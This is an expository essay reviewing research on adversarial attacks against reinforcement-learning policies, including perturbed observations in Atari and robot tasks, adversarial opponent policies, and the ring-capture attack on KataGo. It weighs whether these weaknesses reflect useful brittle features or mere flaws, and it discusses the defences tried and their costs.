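Researchers usually describe such tasks as Markov decision processes. These consist of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability $p(s'|s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an attacker and called the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In each state $s$, the attacker picks a false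 observation $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ acts on it. The total discounted reward that the policy can expect from state $s$, called the value of the state, is

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\,|\,\nu(s))\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The policy sees $\nu(s)$, but the rewards and the next state depend on the true state $s$. For a fixed policy, the strongest attacker picks the false observations that make $V$ as low as possible. Since the formula includes the value of the next state, this attacker may pass up a mistake that would slightly reduce the immediate reward to steer the policy into a state from which it can't recover.

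A three-state example shows how an attacker can defeat the best ordinary policy. The policy takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The attacker shows it state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy then takes the wrong action in every state and earns nothing, while a policy that ignores its observations and acts at random still earns some reward.

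Zhang and colleagues use a similar example to prove that an optimal policy may not exist under attack. An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, but the policies that do best from one state can do worse from another. These examples resemble the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, where accuracy and robustness conflict because an attacked input looks like one from the other class. The conflict arises only if the attacker can make a state where one action is best look like a state where a different action is best.

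They also prove a limit on the damage:

$$\max_s\left\{V_\pi(s)-V_{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\right\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

where $V_\pi$ is the value without an attack, $V_{\pi,\nu^*}$ is the value under the strongest attack, and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical action probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no action in common. The constant is

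$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. No attack can lower a policy's value by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the distance stays below about 0.01. It is far too loose to certify most real policies, but it suggests adding a training penalty for changes in the action probabilities within $B(s)$.

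The penalty worked much better than adversarial training borrowed from image classification. Scores in Pong range from −21 to 21. An ordinary DQN policy scored 21 without an attack and −21 when PGD could change each pixel by 1/255. Adversarial training, with half the frames under attack, produced a policy that scored only 10.1 without an attack and still scored −21 with one. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained with the penalty scored 21 in both cases. On a simulated humanoid robot, the penalty raised the total reward per episode from 5,271 to 6,624 without an attack and from 884 to 6,074 under the strongest attack they tried.

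If the humanoid policy's sensitivity had been useful, penalising it should have lowered the return when there was no attack. The return rose instead, which suggests that much of the sensitivity served no purpose. But the humanoid is hard to train, and the penalty may also have raised the return by making training more stable.

### Whether robust policies earn less

Later attackers plan further ahead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training the attacker by reinforcement learning too, alternating between it and the policy. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues used such an attacker and five other attacks on four simulated robots. The learned attacker reduced the return of an ordinary policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, from 3,081 to 79, while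 the next most effective attack reduced it only to 756.

They compared ordinary training, training against the strongest attacker, and a method of their own called BARPO. The table gives average returns without an attack, followed by returns under the most damaging of the six attacks:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Training against the strongest attacker | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
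| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker made the policies far more robust, but lowered their returns by 32% to 72% when there was no attack. Li and colleagues argue that the tasks do not require this loss. They consider decision processes in which a permitted perturbation never changes which action is best. In such processes, some policy is optimal both with and without an attacker.

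In their account, the difficulty is finding that policy. Training improves a policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. The strongest attacker lowers the training objective wherever the policy is fragile, and these low areas cut off mediocre robust policies from better ones. Even in a simple example, training reached a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies. BARPO uses an attacker that changes the policy's action probabilities as much as possible, instead of the one that does the most damage. It also mixes in some ordinary training.

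BARPO's results support this explanation, since its returns without an attack were close to or higher than those of ordinary training. The theory is less conclusive because it assumes that perturbations never change the best action and does not show that this holds for a particular robot and budget. BARPO's policies still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under the most damaging attack.

Stronger attacks might reduce those returns further. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran 432 versions of one learned attack, each with different training settings, against six defences. The settings that worked best against one defence were seldom among the best against another, so a test with only a few settings can make a policy look more robust than it is. They used 2,328 learned attackers per policy, while earlier studies typically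 used 30 to 200.

Their comparison did not include BARPO, but it suggests that in practice, robustness still means lower performance when there is no attack. On each of three robots, the policy with the best worst-case return scored lower without an attack than at least one of the more fragile policies. On Walker2d, for example, the most robust policy scored 4,627 without an attack and 2,155 in the worst case, while the most fragile one scored 6,403 and 185.

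### Perturbations that work in several games

If policies rely on non-robust features of a game, a perturbation that reverses such a feature in one frame should also work in many others. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from one random frame and added it, unchanged, to every frame of a different episode. In another test, the perturbation came from a policy for a different game. All perturbations had the same L2 norm, and random noise of that size did little harm.

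The table gives the damage as a percentage of the difference between the policy's normal score and the score from choosing the worst action every time:

| Game | New perturbation for every frame | One perturbation from the same game | One perturbation from another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 64.6% | 76.4% | 49.6% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 82.1% | 96.1% | 81.6% | 2.7% |
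| JamesBond | 9.8% | 61.2% | 91.0% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 75.0% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 81.5% | 51.7% | 31.2% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 99.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 4.5% |

A single perturbation reused on every frame often did more damage than a new one computed for each frame. In JamesBond, the player has to jump over obstacles. The per-frame perturbations pushed the policy towards many different actions, but the single perturbation kept pushing it towards one action that made its jumps too short. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the actions that changed became the same action, and the player got stuck.

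Korkmaz concludes that the perturbation corresponds to a non-robust feature that the policy uses to choose that action, and that such features belong to the games themselves. The evidence does not fully support this, because a useless flaw could also push the policy constantly towards one action, just as the corrupted weight in the imaginary classifier pushes every image towards "ostrich".

The transfer between games may even be evidence against useful features as the explanation. A pattern that helps a policy choose well in Pong would not obviously help in RoadRunner, where the screen and the actions are different. The policies might share general features of Atari graphics, but they might also share a flaw that comes from their architecture or training method. The transfer also depended heavily on the attack. The figures in the table come from a method that favours changing few pixels.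 When the perturbations were instead made as short as possible, the damage from another game's perturbation was still above 90% in RoadRunner and Pong, but fell to 30.4% in JamesBond and below 4% in the other three games.

*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the shared directions as evidence that policies learn an approximately linear structure. Such a structure would explain why one perturbation works on many frames, but a linear rule can have useful or useless weights. Kos and Song found a less orderly structure when they mapped a Pong policy's actions around a single frame, with many small regions that training on attacked frames seemed to break up further.

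### What adversarial training changes in a policy

A second study, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), compared ordinary policies with policies trained by the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues. Korkmaz looked for the smallest perturbation that changed each policy's action, and found some within 1/255 even for the penalty-trained policies. This is consistent with the perfect Pong score under attack, because a policy may not lose a point when one action changes.

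Korkmaz then separated each perturbation into spatial frequencies, from high (fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel) to low (gradual changes across the screen). The perturbations for the robust policies had more of their energy at low frequencies. The training had therefore moved the remaining weaknesses away from fine detail, much as adversarial training makes image classifiers less sensitive to fine detail but more easily confused by fog.

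To see which parts of the screen mattered, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured

$$K(i,j)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a_{ij})$$

where $a^*$ is the action the policy prefers for the original frame and $a_{ij}$ is the one it prefers after pixel $(i,j)$ has gone black. A large value means that this pixel can make the policy choose an action it would otherwise rate much lower.

In BankHeist, both policies were sensitive to the area around the fuel gauge, which is sensible because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In RoadRunner, the ordinary policy was sensitive to a part of the screen that the player can never enter. In Freeway, the ordinary policy was sensitive to pixels in the area where the player moves, while the robust policy was sensitive to pixels that formed a regular grid. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training removes some non-robust features and creates others.

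The grid looks more like an artefact of the network's filters than something in the game. If it doesn't help the policy choose its actions, it is a malfunction that robust training has added. Korkmaz calls all these sensitivities non-robust features, but did not measure whether any of them, apart from the obvious case of the fuel gauge, helps a policy earn reward.

### The missing relabelling experiment

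Part of the argument about classifiers carries over to policies. Like ordinary classifier training, ordinary reinforcement learning rewards average performance and includes no attacker. Attacks also transfer between policies, as they do between classifiers. But the best evidence for useful non-robust features in images comes from the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, and none of the studies of policies described here includes a similar experiment.

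One obstacle is that a game frame has no correct label. As Korkmaz points out, the only objective measure of a policy is its total reward, and changing an action isn't necessarily bad for the policy. The training data also depend on the policy, because its actions determine which frames it sees next.

Researchers could get around this with imitation learning, in which a new policy learns to copy recorded actions. They would record frames from a good policy's games and alter each one slightly so that the policy preferred a different action. They would then train a new policy to choose those actions when shown the altered frames, and let it play the unaltered game. In a deterministic version, the target would always be the action that follows the good policy's original choice in a fixed list, so learning from the visible situation would teach the new policy to play wrongly. If the new policy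 still earned more reward than a random one, the perturbations must have contained information about good play.

A failure would be harder to interpret for a policy than for a classifier. A classifier that gets 44% of its images right is clearly better than chance, but a policy that gets 44% of its actions right may lose every game, since each mistake takes it into situations it has not learned to handle. Researchers could instead count how often the new policy agrees with the original one on unaltered frames. But high agreement might only mean that the new policy had recovered the original's quirks, as Wallace argued about classifiers.

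### An opponent that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues let the attacker control only the victim's opponent, much as a pedestrian can change a self-driving car's camera image only by moving. Two robots compete in a physics simulator. Each robot's policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

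The victims were existing policies that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues kept the victim fixed, which turns a game for two into a task for one. If $T$ gives the next state after both players' actions, the attacker faces

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\,|\,s)$$

where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's action and $a_v$ is the action that the victim's policy $\pi_v$ takes in state $s$. The victim has become part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find a way to beat it without access to its weights. The attacker received a reward only at the end of each game and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Researchers later used this approach against Go programs.

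In the game "You Shall Not Pass", a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. A normal blocker trained through self-play stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position. The runner fell over without any contact.

To test whether the runner was reacting to what it observed, Gleave and colleagues replaced its information about the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position. This masked runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it lost 78% against the normal blocker, compared with 47% for the unmasked runner. The runner normally benefited from observing its opponent, but the adversary used those observations to beat it.

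The results in the other games were more mixed. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also won without standing up. In sumo wrestling, a player loses by falling, so the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. It won 88% of its games against one victim, which kept falling over when it tried to tackle. Against two others it won 62% and 45%, less than normal opponents did. Kneeling is also stable, so the adversary may have won partly through sound tactics.

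### What the controls rule out

The runner may have learned a brittle solution fitted to the opponents it trained against in self-play, or it may malfunction on some inputs because training never shaped its response to them.

The test with the masked runner shows that the adversary does not win by blocking the way or by being a better player. Gleave and colleagues also tested opponents that moved at random and lifeless opponents that did not control their bodies. In "You Shall Not Pass", these won less than 1% of games. A lifeless robot also collapses, so the runner can cope with a fallen opponent, and the adversary's particular posture or movements must matter. The runner had trained against old versions of its opponent, and the earliest of these presumably fell over often.

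The controls are less informative in the other games. In sumo, a lifeless robot falls and loses almost immediately. In the penalty shootout, random and lifeless goalkeepers won up to half of their games, so some of the adversary's success may come from kickers that would have missed anyway.

The victim's internal activity also supports the conclusion that unfamiliar input is not enough to make the victim fail. Gleave and colleagues recorded the outputs of 128 units in the victim's network during games against a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model to them. Under this model, the activity during games against the adversary was the least likely, but the activity against a random opponent was only slightly more likely. The adversary therefore pushes the network into unusual states, but a random opponent does so almost as much and rarely wins.

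This evidence is consistent with both a brittle solution and a malfunction. In either case, most strange postures could have no effect on the network. If it learned a rule that fits ordinary opponents, it might react wrongly only to postures that imitate a cue the rule relies on, such as the start of a tackle. If it has a few blind spots that serve no purpose, it might react wrongly only after an attacker searched for the postures that trigger them.

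Gleave and colleagues found that the adversary won much less often when they replaced the humanoid sumo wrestlers with four-legged robots. They take this as evidence that observing more dimensions makes a policy easier to attack, since the victim now observed 15 numbers describing the opponent's position instead of 24. But the bodies changed as well, and a four-legged robot presumably falls less easily, so the comparison is weak evidence about the number of dimensions.

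Retraining the runner comes closest to a removal test. After further training against the adversary alone, the runner lost only about 10% of games to it but could no longer play effectively against the normal blocker. When trained against a mix of both opponents, it resisted the adversary but lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from 48% in the same set of tests. Gleave and colleagues, citing Ilyas and colleagues, suggest that the original runner may use features that help against normal opponents but are easy to manipulate.

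The nine-point increase fits this suggestion, but it could also be a side effect of retraining. Retraining another copy of the runner against only the normal blocker would show how much skill the runner loses from retraining itself.

Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. This suggests that the retrained runners no longer fell over just from watching an opponent, so the attacker had to win by physical contact. The confusion was therefore a specific weakness that training could largely remove, though the training may have made the runners slightly worse in ordinary games.

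The brittle-solution reading has slightly more support, because the runner benefits from watching its opponent and seemed to lose some skill when it became harder to confuse. But seeing the opponent could help even if the network also had an unrelated flaw in how it processes strange postures. The recurrence test, with several independently trained runners facing the same adversary, would help distinguish the two explanations, but the self-play study released only one runner for this game.

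## The cyclic attack on Go programs

Several teams have built strong Go programs independently, so researchers can test whether the same weakness recurs across them, which they could not do with a single robot runner. The simulated robots also played below human level and may have been easy to beat for that reason alone, whereas the best Go programs play far better than any person.

### Capture, liberties and living groups

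Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones from the board.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. Most living groups enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture the group, the opponent would have to fill both, but a stone placed in one eye has no liberty of its own while the other eye is open. A group that can't avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

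A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for going second. People usually agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting, but the standard computer rules count every stone still on the board.

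### A network and a search

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, a program by David Wu that was then the strongest publicly available for Go. KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

KataGo usually combines the network with a tree search, which examines possible continuations one position at a time. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. On its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move $c$ with the highest

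$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move $c$, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for the move. $S(c)$ is the number of positions examined after $c$, $S$ is the number examined from the current position, including itself, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that have high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the search ends, KataGo tends to play the move it examined most.

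The search can correct the network only if it reaches positions that the network evaluates accurately. If the network evaluates a group wrongly until just before its capture, the search has to look that far ahead to find the mistake.

KataGo learns by self-play. Its policy learns to match the results of the search, and its value learns to predict who wins. Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network they attacked was about as strong as a weak professional without search, and stronger than all human players with more than 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimated its rating at over 600 points above the top human's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

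### Tricking KataGo into passing

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo's network fixed and trained an adversary to beat it, as Gleave and colleagues had done with robots. They could query the network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary's network was much smaller and started from random weights. The adversary chose its moves by search, usually with 600 visits, and used KataGo's policy to simulate KataGo's replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the final network, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

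The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. The scattered stones were dead by human standards, but under the computer rules they prevented KataGo from scoring the territory around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points after its last move, but KataGo lost by an average of 86 points once the adversary passed.

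Some people objected that KataGo had only played by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for doing so, and that it had trained on these rules more than on any other set. Even so, the pass attack is weak evidence about how KataGo evaluates positions. The attack's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and the attack stopped working at 32. With a hand-written rule against early passing, KataGo also beat the adversary in all 1,000 test games, but the rule sometimes forced it to make a damaging move when it should have passed.

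### The attack on ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place, gradually increasing KataGo's search to 131,072 visits. The adversary learned a different attack, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds the group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. The capture is usually large enough to decide the game.

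In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began setting up the inner group at move 20 and surrounding the ring at move 74. KataGo could still have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for a few months might find. In such games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

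The attack still worked when KataGo searched much more than it needs to beat any person. These results are for KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search does help. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits and picked the last position in each that it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But with further training, the adversary learned to set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it did not find the right move even with a billion.

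The adversary is a poor Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked at about the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. The adversary still predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's, which may have made it lose some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The adversary therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

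### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even top professionals almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's policy to predict its opponents' moves.

People can apply the idea more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo-based player on KGS, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

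The weakness is therefore not unique to one network. But the programs may share it because most of them copy the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by combining self-play with tree search. All the programs that these attacks beat probably also used convolutional networks.

### Inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of almost identical positions to find out what KataGo was reacting to. One position in each pair contained a complete ring. They made the other by moving one stone or changing the colour of one or two, which broke the ring but left the best move and the groups' liberties the same. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions very differently.

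They then compared the 2022 network's internal activity between paired positions. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) differed across the whole board. There was no comparable difference in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when Wang and colleagues compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. Moving a stone had no such effect when the ring was already broken in both positions.

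These measurements show that the ring itself matters and where in the network its effect is strongest, but not how the network reaches the wrong judgement, because the researchers did not change the channels to see whether KataGo would then play correctly. Other differences between the older and retrained networks begin before layer 26, so these channels may only pass on an earlier mistake.

Wu proposed an explanation in a 2023 online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count a group's liberties by having each stone pass a running total to the next. In a simplified form, stone $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ the message

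$$m_{i\to j}=\ell_i+\sum_{k\neq j}m_{k\to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and the sum includes the messages from its other neighbours in the group. In a line of five stones with one liberty each, the middle stone receives a total of two from each side, adds its own, and correctly gets five.

A ring has no end where the counting can stop. Suppose a ring of 12 stones has four liberties, each next to a single stone. After 24 steps, the messages have gone round the ring twice in each direction. Each stone has then received eight liberties from each side, so its count is at least 16 instead of four, and a group in serious danger looks safe.

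A correct method would need to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu thinks this would use more of the network's capacity and be harder to learn, so it was "not worth it" when large rings were so rare. He estimates that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games. In *Ars Technica article about go*, another forum user, luigi, quotes Wu as adding that such groups are often alive anyway, so the wrong method often gives the right answer even then. Small rings, such as those around a single eye, are common and easy for the network to recognise.

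Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what happens, but he called it a hypothesis without direct confirmation. Breaking the ring usually removes the error even when the inner group remains surrounded, which fits his account but also fits many other explanations. KataGo receives liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so the network doesn't have to work them all out. It must still judge whether a group can make eyes or gain liberties later, and the same kind of double counting could affect that judgement.

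A more specific test would use rings of different lengths with the same number of liberties. Messages go around a short ring more times than a long one in a fixed number of layers, so among large rings, KataGo should overestimate the liberties of the shorter ones more. No interpretability study seems to have settled the question. In the discussion with Wu, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network said that a group working on a related liberty-counting problem had made little progress.

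### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect Go programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers trained it against the attack by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way. They later increased this share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

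Tseng and colleagues attacked two newer KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. Ring attacks beat both, although the May 2024 network had trained on examples of the attacks that beat its predecessor. The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo gives up two stones and plays as if it can recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is also hard for people to learn to use against KataGo at higher search settings.

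The second defence was an arms race that began with the 2022 network. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The improved KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries if it had at least 16 visits, so training on new attacks had not simply erased its defences against old ones. But new variants of the attack kept working. They differed in the size and position of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These differences matter little to a human player, who in every variant could capture the inner group before losing the ring.

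The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can exchange information directly with any other. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch by self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. Without further training, the original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. A retrained adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

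The last column of the table gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the victim's:

| Network under attack | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
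| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure is so high because the transformer had little training and the attacker's total includes the computation used to train the original adversary. Retraining the adversary took about 73% as much computation as training the transformer.

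The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round network at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the 2022 network almost every time at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think that training on enough different attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. The obstacle is computation, since finding the attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much of it as learning to defend against them.

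The transformer result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, though Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. A transformer might still learn a method that counts some liberties twice, but nobody has shown that it does. Wu's other point, that large rings are too rare in ordinary games for a network to learn the correct method, applies to both kinds of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how rings work.

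Large groups may also be hard for quite different systems. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested whether a language model that plays Go could tell when a move leaves a group with exactly one liberty, and found that the model was less accurate for larger groups. This is weak support, because the test did not examine rings.

### What a correct rule would cost

Recurrence gives the clearest result of the three tests for a brittle solution. Programs from different teams misjudge rings of stones, and so does a network with a different architecture. But the same style of training could have given them all a flaw that doesn't help them play, so the prediction test is still needed.

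If Wu is right, the network judges groups by a method that gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of ordinary games, and the attacker makes it fail by building a shape those games rarely contain. That method would be a brittle solution. But nobody has measured the part of Wu's explanation that this conclusion depends on. The network may instead have learned a sound method for ordinary groups and have a separate flaw that large rings trigger.

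The history of the attack offers some support for Wu's view. Midway through its training, the adversary was beating KataGo, which was playing without search, by capturing large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. This suggests that KataGo has trouble with large groups in general and that rings make it worse, but it does not show that the trouble comes from a useful rule.

The removal test is whether KataGo would play worse without the weakness. No opponent can exploit perfect play in Go, so KataGo's rule can be efficient only if a correct rule would take up capacity or training that a limited network could use better elsewhere.

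If large rings decide fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary games, a rule that judges them perfectly can raise KataGo's win rate in ordinary games by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training would favour the simpler rule if the correct one lowered the win rate by more than that through worse play in other positions. Nobody has measured this effect.

The network from the nine-round arms race became weaker in ordinary play. The 2022 network it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Learning to handle rings may have weakened it, but 18% of its training games in each round were against a strange and generally weak opponent, which could have harmed its play in other ways. KataGo's official networks kept improving while training on a much smaller share of ring positions. They also had more training and a new design, so their improvement doesn't show that learning about rings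 did no harm to their ordinary play.

Games against a very early KataGo network point to another way efficiency could matter. As the adversary got better at beating strong networks, it began to lose more often to this weak one. Based on a sample of games, Wang and colleagues suggest that the weak network didn't detect the trap but made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its group. A stronger player avoids such moves because they usually waste a turn, so it lacks this accidental protection.

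None of the defended networks is free of the weakness, so nobody has yet properly tested whether removing it makes a network worse at ordinary play. Researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same number of games, giving one enough varied ring positions to make it resist new attacks. If the two were equally strong against ordinary opponents, there would be no reason to call the simpler rule efficient.
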